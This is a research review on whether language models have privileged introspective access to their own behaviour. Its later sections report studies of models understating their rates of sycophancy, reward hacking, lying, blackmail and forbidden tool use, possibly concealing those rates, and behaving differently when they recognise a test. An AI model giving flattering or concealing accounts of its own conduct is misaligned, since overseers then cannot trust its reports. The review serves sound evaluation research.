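Privileged access is information that a model has about itself and that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The argument that a model has it rests on four premises:

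1. The model predicts its own answers better than a second model does.
2. The second model had the same evidence about those answers.
3. The second model is no less able to use that evidence.
4. No other difference between the two models explains the gap.

If all four premises are true, the first model must have used something that only it has. The premises about evidence and ability rule out some uninteresting explanations. A second model that has never been shown the first one's diagnoses has no way to learn that the first answers "no" after every normal ECG, and a weak model might not find the pattern even in a thousand diagnoses. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook.

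Binder and colleagues say a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. This definition controls for differences in evidence and ability. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is unlikely to qualify, because the name probably appears in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" could qualify, but not if the training data contained many corrections of the model's arithmetic, since another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

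In their experiments, Binder and colleagues give the second model examples of the first model's behaviour instead of the first model's training data. They assume the examples are roughly as useful for the task.

### Predicting itself and predicting another

The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers recorded each model's answers at temperature 0, turned them into questions about a property of the answer, such as its second letter, and fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 of these examples. The training questions came from six datasets, including unfinished Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and choices about wealth or power. The test questions asked about the same properties but came from six other datasets, including lists of animals and MMLU exam questions. For example, a model trained to predict the second letter of the country it would name was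 tested on predicting the second letter of the animal it would name.

Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own answers from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of that increase must come from fewer refusals. The researchers also trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first, and repeated this with the models' roles swapped. Trained models rarely refuse, so refusals don't affect the comparison between them.

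| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's answers | Accuracy on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Testing both directions protects the premise of equal ability. GPT-4o is the more capable model, yet it predicts Llama 16.7 points worse than Llama does. If Llama were simply better at this kind of task, it should also win on GPT-4o's answers, and it loses there by 12.8 points. Suppose each score is the sum of the predictor's general skill $s_i$, the predictability $t_j$ of the model it predicts, and a bonus $\delta$ for predicting itself. The skill and predictability terms then cancel:

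$$\delta = \frac{A_{11} + A_{22} - A_{12} - A_{21}}{2} = \frac{48.5 + 49.4 - 36.6 - 31.8}{2} \approx 14.8 \text{ points}.$$

GPT-4 also predicted itself much better than GPT-4o predicted it. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points, which Binder and colleagues attribute to its weaker general abilities.

An outsider might catch up with more training examples, so the researchers varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama's answers levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, 13 points below Llama's own score. This supports the premise of equal evidence, but only for examples like these, which give the question and one property of the answer, such as its third letter. If Llama continued a list of countries with "Honduras", GPT-4o would be given the third letter, "n", but not the country. Llama was given no more than that in training, but it can produce the whole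 answer itself. An outsider trained on complete answers would be harder for Llama to outperform.

### Why the outsider studies the retrained model

Training a model to predict its own answers also slightly changes those answers. The evaluator therefore has to score predictions against the retrained Llama, which is the model making the self-predictions. Suppose GPT-4o had instead been trained on the original Llama's answers, and the retraining had changed 5 answers in 100. Even if GPT-4o predicted the original perfectly, it would get those five wrong, and its lower score would wrongly suggest that it lacked information available only to Llama.

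Binder and colleagues therefore trained the outsider on the retrained model's behaviour. They expect this to give the outsider a slight advantage, since its examples match the behaviour it has to predict. Llama's own training examples came from its behaviour before retraining, so if it relied only on them, it would be predicting from outdated examples.

Retraining could also make a model's answers less varied and so easier to predict. That would help both GPT-4o and Llama, so it can't easily explain why Llama does better. The researchers resampled the test questions so that the answers were about equally varied before and after training, and the results held.

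### Changing the model's behaviour

A model could predict its own answers by using a description of its habits that it learned during training. To test this, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical answers. This also changed how GPT-4o answered other questions. For example, it might now continue a list of countries with "China" instead of "Somalia".

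The researchers then asked the changed model to predict its own behaviour on questions where its answer had changed. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that recited a stored description should have matched the old behaviour more often. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

This experiment bears on the fourth premise because it makes memorised self-knowledge a less likely explanation, but it has no second model. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to shift in the same way, and they call the evidence indirect. They also noticed that models trained on more than 1,000 answers lost the ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in self-prediction examples would reduce this loss. Without such a remedy, a developer who keeps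 fine-tuning a model can't assume that its self-predictions will still match its behaviour.

Naphade and colleagues used a more artificial method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its answers with words drawn at random from a list of 50. When asked, the model could then correctly name the first or second word of its answer, although it had never been trained on such questions. They take this as a sign that introspection can develop from ordinary training. But the model may have learned to produce a certain word whenever a certain question appears in the prompt, including when the prompt asks for a prediction. A second model trained on the same 500 questions would presumably learn the same words, so the result doesn't meet the argument's first premise.

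### Where the advantage disappears

The trained models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response any better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that this is because the models predict by simulating their own answers, and that a model may be able to simulate one word without writing anything down, but probably not a whole story.

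The advantage also vanished for sycophancy. The researchers trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The behaviour is therefore fairly predictable, but a model can learn to predict it from a record of Llama's behaviour. The argument for privileged access requires a model to predict itself better than an outside model can, so it fails for sycophancy. An evaluator can use an outside predictor to forecast this behaviour without losing accuracy.

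Training GPT-4o to predict its own answers didn't give it broader self-knowledge either. The Situational Awareness Dataset tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 on a task about predicting tokens, which resembles the training. But its overall score was 0.48, against 0.49 for a version trained on similar tasks that needed no self-prediction.

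### A model is always most similar to itself

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways besides access to their own workings. Song and colleagues object that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so its statements may fit its own behaviour best even without special access. If both models predict Llama's behaviour by reporting what they consider a sensible answer, Llama will be right more often, because its idea of a sensible answer is closer to how it behaves. Testing in both directions doesn't remove this advantage, because the difference between the two models is the same either way.

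This objection targets the fourth premise. To answer it, an evaluator needs a second model so similar to the first that similarity cannot explain a gap. Song and colleagues tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including pairs this similar. Some were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines their starting values before training.

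A model's stated preferences agreed poorly with those implied by its probabilities, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.25. But if a model has privileged access to itself, its stated preferences could still match its own probabilities better than they match a near-identical model's.

To test this, they correlated model A's prompted preferences with model B's probabilities for every pair, including each model with itself. In simplified form, their analysis is

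$$r_{AB} = \alpha + \beta\, s_{AB} + \gamma\,[A = B],$$

where $r_{AB}$ is that correlation, $s_{AB}$ is how similar the two models' probabilities are, and the bracket is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access should make $\gamma$ positive, because a model would then match itself better than its similarity to itself predicts.

On grammar, the slope $\beta$ was 0.10, so prompted answers fitted similar models better, but there was no positive same-model effect. Versions with different seeds were statistically indistinguishable from the model itself, and pairs from the same family or from unrelated families fitted slightly better than their similarity predicted. The largest models showed the same pattern when analysed separately.

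Grammar questions may be too demanding, so the researchers repeated the test with word prediction, using four sets of 1,000 items. Two sets came from Wikipedia and the news, and two consisted of nonsense sentences and random words. Items in the last two sets have no correct continuation that could lead all the models to the same answer, so a model's knowledge of its own preferences should be easier to detect. The researchers still found no same-model effect.

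### What the null result can rule out

None of the 21 models had been trained in self-prediction. Binder and colleagues also found very little self-knowledge before training, so the two studies are compatible. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models or another setting might give a positive result. They suggest that fine-tuning and uncontrolled similarity could explain the earlier positive result.

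Their regression may also miss access that is real but unreliable. Suppose a model's prompted answers reflect its own probabilities, but with so much unrelated noise that the two correlate at only 0.25. If a near-identical model's probabilities correlate with the first model's at 0.9, the prompted answers should correlate with the second model's probabilities at 0.225 (0.25 × 0.9). The difference of 0.025 is easy to miss. The correlation also falls in exact proportion to similarity, so the regression would attribute the whole difference to $s_{AB}$ and leave $\gamma$ at zero.

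Before the control for similarity, unrelated models scored only 0.03 below the model itself on grammar. Song and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the models answer from knowledge they all share. The gap could also be this small if each model had noisy access to its own probabilities and those probabilities were similar enough across models.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used both training and closely related models, though for a different task. They trained models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B, which are patterns in its internal activity that respond to a particular kind of text, such as city names. A judge model scored each description out of 100 against a reference description.

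| Model that writes the description | Score on new features |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a prepared translation | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without one | 63.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |

Li and colleagues present this as evidence of privileged access because the model beats Qwen and the larger 70B model in its own family. But two closely related models did just as well, so the advantage isn't exclusive to the model being described. The 70B model gained 10 points when the researchers first trained a translation between its internal activity and the smaller model's. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the models encoding information in incompatible ways. This supports the similarity objection, although the task was to describe features rather than predict answers.

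### A model that guesses its own temperature

The dispute is partly about what should count as access. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. In their example, a Gemini model writes a short sentence about elephants and then judges from it whether its temperature setting is high or low. A correct judgement qualifies because the setting affects the sentence, which in turn affects the judgement.

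Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. Their stricter definition of introspection requires a process that is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

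Four GPT and Gemini models, tested at temperatures from 0 to 2, nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Models judging their own sentences were no more accurate than other models shown the same request and sentence, and none did better than guessing. So the argument for privileged access fails at its first premise here too.

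Self-prediction has trouble meeting the compute condition because an outsider who can use the model can ask it the original question, which takes about as much computation as asking it to predict a one-word answer and is more accurate. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone could run the model instead. Applied strictly to behaviour, the condition would exclude their successes with short answers, although Song and colleagues cite those experiments as evidence of privileged access. A model would clearly meet the condition if it could foresee the result of a long piece of work without doing it, but the trained models failed to predict long answers.

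### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues tested something closer to this with Introspect-Bench, on models with no extra training in self-prediction. The benchmark has 796 items in four tasks. A model predicts a particular word of its own answer, predicts its choice in a moral dilemma after reasoning, identifies which prompt produced one of its texts, or guesses a secret word from clues it wrote in another conversation. Models generally scored higher on themselves than the other models did on them on average (p = 0.021).

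This supports the first premise, but the test doesn't establish the others. The other models weren't given the reference model's answers to learn from, so they didn't have equal evidence. A model can also beat the average of its competitors and still lose to the best of them, so the test doesn't establish equal ability. It also lacks a near-identical model for comparison, so the result could come from similarity alone.

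The wording of the tasks makes similarity a likely explanation. The published prompt for the first task asks for the word "you will output". If the other models received that prompt unchanged, they were predicting their own answers, and the comparison measured only how alike the models are. A model asked for its first word can also start answering instead of predicting. Questions about a property of the answer avoid this weakness. In the clue game, a model's clues follow its own associations, so a fresh copy with the same associations will find the answer easy to guess. Nearly every model scored above 90% on that task anyway.

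If a model could predict the answer it would reach by reasoning through a dilemma, its users could skip the reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned answers than its "gut" answers were, but this result compares two prompts given to one model, so it doesn't address the first premise. If Gemini could predict GPT-5.2's reasoned answers just as closely, the predictions wouldn't require special access.

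Naphade and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-32B for the cause. In one late layer, asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention over more of the dilemma's text. Copying this attention pattern into the run that produced the gut answer accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They suggest that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as reasoning would. If so, the model may be analysing the dilemma more carefully rather than using any knowledge of its future choice. Another model that analysed the dilemma as carefully might predict the choice equally well.

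### Swapping explanations between models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own criteria by checking whether a model's explanation helps an outside predictor more than another model's does. For comparison, they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They required the same answer because the substitute would otherwise often have supported the opposite one. The predictors also came from other families, so a shared family style couldn't make either explanation more useful to them.

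The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Family of the reference model | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Share of the gain that the other explanation provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
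| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5), and all five 95% intervals exclude zero. The advantage persisted even when the other model was stronger, which supports the premise of equal ability. But it is small. Predictors without explanations make about 28 errors per 100 questions, so the advantage is roughly one more correct prediction per 100. About nine tenths of the benefit of explanations comes from information that a model from another company can also supply.

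Most of the models reason before they answer, and they may draw on that hidden reasoning when they explain themselves. This would be a trivial kind of privileged access, since an outsider could read the reasoning too if the company released it. The Gemma 3 models don't reason before answering, so Mayne and colleagues reasonably treat their advantage as the best evidence of an introspective effect, even though it is the smallest.

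The premise of equal evidence is weak here because the substitute explanation comes from a model that is justifying its own answer and hasn't studied the reference model's other answers. The explanation describes the substitute's criteria, which may differ from the reference model's even when both answer "no" for the same patient. A fairer comparison would use a model that is first shown a few hundred of the reference model's diagnoses and then explains the one in question.

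Similarity could also account for the advantage of a model's own explanations. A model that tends to weigh age heavily will mention age when it explains one patient's diagnosis and weigh it again for the next patient. Its explanation then predicts its behaviour because both come from the same habit, without the model having observed that habit. Mayne and colleagues excluded explanations from the same family, which keeps the comparison clean but leaves out the models that could test whether similarity is responsible. If Gemma 3 12B's explanations predicted Gemma 3 27B's answers as well as the larger model's own explanations did, the advantage would come from belonging to the same family.

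Other evidence from 2026 adds little support. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The trained models did much better than untrained ones, but that comparison doesn't address the first premise, and the researchers say they don't mean to imply introspection or privileged access. The first premise nearly fails for rates of behaviour, where Blandfort and Pawar found an advantage of only 0.02 in correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

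### A test with near-identical models

Binder and colleagues trained their models but compared only models that were quite different, while Song and colleagues compared near-identical models without training them. An evaluator could combine the two designs by taking two versions of an open model that differ only in random seed and training each to predict itself.

Suppose the two versions give different yes/no answers about 200 of 1,000 heart patients. For each of these 200, the first version's prediction of its own answer must match either that answer or the second version's. If its predictions draw only on what the two versions have in common, they should match each version about 100 times. If they matched its own answers 130 times and the second version's 70 times, the result would be more than four standard errors from an even split, so the predictions would contain something specific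 to the first version. Unlike the regression, this test can detect noisy access, because it uses only the questions on which the two versions differ.

The evaluator would then train the second version on the first one's answers about other patients and have it predict the same 200. If the second version also got about 130 right, the record would be enough to explain the first version's success. If it did clearly worse, the first version would have an advantage that is hard to explain by the record, general ability or a shared origin.

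Some of the 200 differences would come from near ties, where an answer could change from one run to the next. The evaluator should ask both versions every question several times and drop any patient for whom either version's answers vary.

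## A model predicting its own tendencies

A hospital that uses a model for second opinions may want to know how often it abandons a correct diagnosis when a doctor objects. That is a rate over many conversations. If $c$ is a kind of situation and $x$ is one conversation of that kind, the rate is

$$R(c) = \sum_x P(x \mid c)\,P(\text{gives way} \mid x).$$

A model picks each token after one run through its network, called a *forward pass*. When it reads an objection to one diagnosis, its forward passes determine how likely it is to give way in that conversation, but none of them computes the average over all the other conversations it could have had. Blandfort and Pawar therefore hypothesize that how often the model gives way overall is represented only in its parameters, as the policy that produces its answers, and that the model can't read this rate from its current activity. This may be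 partly wrong, because a general inclination to defer could be active in every forward pass and give the model some information about its overall rate. But the model couldn't use that general inclination to determine whether it gives way more often on chemistry than on law.

Their training experiments suggest that answering property questions and predicting one's own rates of behaviour are separate abilities. They trained four models on 30,000 property questions like those of Binder and colleagues, then checked whether the models had also become better at predicting their own rates of behaviour.

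| Model | Accuracy on a property of one answer | Correlation between self-reported and measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

All four became clearly better at predicting single answers, but their predictions of rates hardly changed. A good score on single answers is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe its own tendencies.

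### Asking a model for its rates

The main study tested 15 methods for predicting how 12 model entries would behave on nine evaluations. The evaluations cover exam knowledge, sycophancy, cheating for points, demographic bias, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, harmful acts such as blackmail, and two behaviours of an airline's booking agent. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured rates, and a method that predicts the same rate everywhere scores 0.

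In the simplest method, *self-report*, the evaluator describes the situation and asks the model in how many of 100 such cases it would, for example, change its answer. In another, the evaluator also shows the model its measured rates of that behaviour in other subjects. In a third, the evaluator shows the model the exact exam questions one at a time, usually 20 per subject. The model predicts its behaviour on each question, and the evaluator averages the predictions.

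| Information given | Model about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves | Outside analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 | – |
| The model's own measured record | +0.19 | – | – | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | – |

More information improved the models' predictions about themselves, but at every level of information some source other than the model's own testimony did better. Predicting from the average measured behaviour of the other models scored +0.53 without asking the model under test any questions, which shows how much of a model's behaviour other models share. A self-prediction can show self-knowledge without beating that figure, since measured behaviour is much more direct evidence than testimony.

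### What the controls rule out

The rise from +0.04 to +0.24 when the question is more specific does not establish self-knowledge, because the model does just as well when it is given the same test questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general". The difference is −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03. A model can probably tell from an obscure law question that any assistant will be easy to talk out of its answer.

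The generic question also differed in format, asking about 100 agents instead of 100 situations, so Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the prompts to differ only in the subject of the final question. Apart from the test questions, nothing before the final question addressed the model as "you". With the exact questions, predictions scored +0.37 about the model itself and +0.38 about agents in general, so the format doesn't explain the result.

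A further objection is that a model might answer the generic question by predicting what it would do itself, so the generic score would also reflect self-knowledge. When the researchers checked this, models' predictions about themselves correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models. If the predictions captured each model's particular tendencies, the gap should have been much larger.

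This comparison is also fairer than the +0.35 for other models' answers, which comes from averaging about ten models and so removes much of their individual error. If $m$ predictors each correlate with the behaviour at $r$ and with one another at $\rho$, their average correlates with it at

$$r\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

With ten predictors, $r = 0.25$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, the result is 0.34. The +0.35 therefore doesn't mean that a typical other model predicts the target's behaviour better than the target does.

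The results don't show that a model is especially good at interpreting its own record. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside analyst given the same record, scored +0.28, compared with the model's +0.19. Sonnet 4 may simply have been a better reader, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. Predictions scored +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another model's.

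Models might also conceal rates they could report accurately. Surveys on sensitive subjects sometimes ask people only how many items on a list apply to them, so that nobody has to admit to a particular one. If the average count is 2.0 for a list of harmless behaviours and 2.3 when giving way under pressure is added, the rate of giving way is about 30%. With six models and four evaluations, this method produced a correlation of 0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10). Concealment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure, though a model that consistently hides its behaviour might also adjust its counts.

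One follow-up did find information specific to the model making the prediction. Models saw the exact exam questions and predicted how a named model would score. Their predictions fitted their own scores (+0.28) better than the named model's scores (+0.21). Reading a question probably involves much of the same processing as answering it, and this influences the prediction whichever model it is about. So a model can have useful information about itself without recognising that the information is about itself.

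### How much there was to know

Self-knowledge can only improve a prediction where a model behaves differently from other models. Let $r_{\text{pool}}$ be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the others, and let $c$ be the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the reliable variation as

$$s = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

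The table compares this share with the correlations for each evaluation.

| Evaluation | Measured behaviour | Model-specific share | Self-report | Self-prediction with exact questions | Other models' average behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Correct exam answers | 0.04 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.83 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.10 | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.89 |
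| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer | intermediate | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | intermediate | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.73 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.62 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.46 |
| τ² transfer | Airline agent hands the customer to a human | 0.69 | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | Treating demographic groups differently | 0.76 | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
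| τ² policy | Airline agent breaks the airline's rules | 0.97 | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks, lethal inaction | not given | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.30 |

On the capability test, models mostly do badly on the same exam subjects. If the ceiling on the correlation is 0.85, predicting a model's results from the other models' average already reaches 0.83. Even a model that predicted exactly how its own results differed from the average could raise the correlation by only 0.02, which is too little for a study of this size to detect. The lack of a self-knowledge effect on this test is therefore almost no evidence against self-knowledge.

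DiscrimEval is a much better test because three quarters of the reliable variation is specific to the model, and most models have 33 scored conditions. With the exact questions, predictions about the model itself and about agents in general both scored +0.26, so naming the model as the subject didn't help.

The τ² evaluations are harder to interpret. With the task's opening material in view, predictions about the model itself scored +0.11 on policy and +0.22 on transfers, compared with −0.09 and +0.02 for predictions about agents in general. This difference is consistent with self-knowledge, and both evaluations have a large model-specific share. But each has only seven scored conditions, so the correlations have a standard error of about 0.4. Other models' answers about themselves also scored about as well or better, at +0.24 on policy and +0.21 on transfers.

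The 0.97 is uncertain for the same reason. It also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper limit because a model may be unable to report some of its stable peculiarities.

### Flattering answers

Naming the model changes its predictions but doesn't make them more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19). With the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves 7 points higher than other agents, so a general tendency to predict low numbers is unlikely to explain the gap on the other six evaluations.

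Part of the shift seems to come from how models interpret the question. Asking "Would you" tends to produce a statement of policy, such as "I would not", which becomes a rate of exactly 0, while asking about agents in general tends to produce a frequency estimate. In the wording experiment, 72% of the standard self-reports were exactly 0, against 49% of the generic answers. Spelling out the misconduct made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from a vague description, but 0% when the prompt explained that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

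A flattering shift isn't always an error. On reward hacking, self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while the generic answers were 31 points too high, so most of the gap on that test comes from overestimating how often other agents reward hack. The models also understated how often they would hand a customer to a human, by 27 points relative to other agents, but that behaviour isn't obviously bad.

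Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question when an evaluator can't measure behaviour directly, because its average bias is smaller. With a plain description, the bias was −7 points, compared with −19 for self-reports. But the average absolute error was 27 points for the generic answers and 25 for the self-reports. The generic question's bias is small partly because overestimates on some evaluations offset underestimates on others. Neither question is reliable for estimating the actual rate of a single behaviour.

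### The signal that remains

A model's predictions could still add something to what is known from other models. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two quantities vary together once a third has been accounted for. If $y$ is the measured behaviour, $p$ the prediction and $z$ the average behaviour of other models, it is

$$r_{yp \cdot z} = \frac{r_{yp} - r_{yz}\,r_{pz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{yz}^2)(1-r_{pz}^2)}}.$$

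On sycophancy, the model's predictions made with the exact questions correlated with its behaviour at 0.37, while other models' behaviour correlated with it at 0.67. If the predictions correlated with other models' behaviour at 0.30, their partial correlation with the model's own behaviour, controlling for other models' behaviour, would be 0.24. At 0.55, it would be about zero, because the predictions would add nothing to what other models' behaviour already showed.

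The average result over all evaluations was +0.12 with the exact questions (95% interval +0.05 to +0.20). Sycophancy and DiscrimEval account for most of this average. For plain self-reports, the average was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The +0.12 is the study's best candidate for self-knowledge, but it could have another source. A model that reads the test questions carefully may notice something that matters for AI agents in general but isn't reflected in the average of this group of models. In a more direct test, the researchers subtracted each model's generic answer from its answer about itself. If the difference contains self-knowledge, it should predict where the model's behaviour departs from the average. Across four versions of this test with six models, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and every interval included zero.

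### Training on a record that changes

An obvious remedy is to train a model on its own behavioural record. Blandfort and Pawar did this with the *acquiescence gap*, a measure of a model's tendency to answer "yes". Suppose a model gives the risk-loving answer to 80% of questions where that answer is "yes", but to only 50% where it is "no". Its gap is then 30 points. The researchers trained each model to predict how often it answers "yes" to various groups of questions, then tested it on 40 new categories.

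Because such training also changes a model's behaviour, the researchers then measured each model again.

| Model | Before training: prediction against own behaviour | After training: prediction against new behaviour | After training: prediction against old behaviour | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
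| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

An evaluator who kept using the old record would overrate Qwen's self-prediction (0.95 instead of 0.85) and underrate Llama's (0.74 instead of 0.93). The error would be small for Gemma and DeepSeek, whose behaviour changed little. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but these figures fit that description only for Qwen. Llama's predictions match its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, as the retrained GPT-4o's did in the experiments of Binder and colleagues.

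Retraining can also make a model's behaviour easier for anyone to predict. After training, Gemma's self-reports on DiscrimEval improved by 0.41. The average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, which means Gemma had become more typical. Subtracting this 0.12 leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to the model.

The corresponding gains for the other models were 0.14 for DeepSeek, 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen, but all three are doubtful. DeepSeek's self-reports improved by only 0.04, and the rest of its gain came from other models' behaviour becoming a worse predictor of DeepSeek's. Another table in the study excludes DiscrimEval for Llama and Qwen because the measured behaviour was too noisy to score. Gemma's and Llama's self-reports on sycophancy got worse after the same training. A developer who trains a model this way therefore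 shouldn't expect the improvement to carry over to behaviours outside the training data.

### Limits of the study

All nine evaluations use public material, which the models may have seen in training. Familiarity should make self-prediction easier, so it strengthens the negative result. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real users. An honest prediction of its behaviour with real users would then count as an error, making self-prediction look worse than it is.

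The agent evaluations are expensive to run, so there is little data from them. Each τ² task has only eight episodes, and the model must predict its behaviour from just the opening of a potentially long interaction. It may therefore predict wrongly because it is hard to foresee how the conversation will develop.

The results also don't rule out that self-knowledge improves with scale. On four evaluations, the large models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Across the 12 entries, self-report accuracy correlated with exam scores at 0.48, which wasn't significant (p ≈ 0.12) but would matter if it held up in a larger group. Of the 13 predictions the researchers made in advance, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

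### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, report far higher correlations. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked five leading models to compare 72 entities of a type they don't disclose. In separate conversations, a user who had won the lottery asked which of two entities to donate to. Each model's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with its donation advice.

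The two questions are very similar, however. In the preference prompt, the model is asked which entity has the most positive impact on the world, and it would naturally recommend donating to the one it names. When the researchers measured preferences again by asking for a complete ranking, the two measurements correlated at only 0.91 to 0.92. The donation advice matched the original preferences more closely than this second measurement did, although the ranking covered only half of the entities. The close match shows that the models' judgements are stable across conversations, but it's weak evidence that a model can predict a different kind of behaviour.

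Refusals are a more demanding test because the preference question doesn't mention them. All five models more often refused to advise on entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The models also answered reading questions after a user promised to donate a prize to a particular entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. The effect was tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. On longer tasks with tools, preferences made no detectable difference, though Slama and colleagues note that the test could have missed a small effect.

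Their controls address different questions from Blandfort and Pawar's. Having the models rank the entities alphabetically showed that the preference rankings weren't arbitrary, and using separate conversations prevented one answer from influencing another. But no control tested whether another model's preferences would predict the behaviour equally well, which seems quite possible. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about a related experiment, found preferences "generally pretty similar across models", and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also reports shared preferences among 20 models that had to perform the tasks they chose.

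Slama and colleagues ask whether preferences affect what users receive. This control isn't essential for that question, since a bias that all models share still affects users, but it is essential if someone cites the correlations as evidence of self-knowledge. An evaluator could run it on the existing data by replacing each model's ranking with another model's and recalculating the correlations with refusals. If the correlations stayed the same, a shared cause would be more likely, such as controversial entities that every model ranks low and avoids discussing.

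Preferences can also be consistent without guiding behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of their other choices of the same kind, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict how they would play the final round of economic games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. Predicted and actual play differed most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

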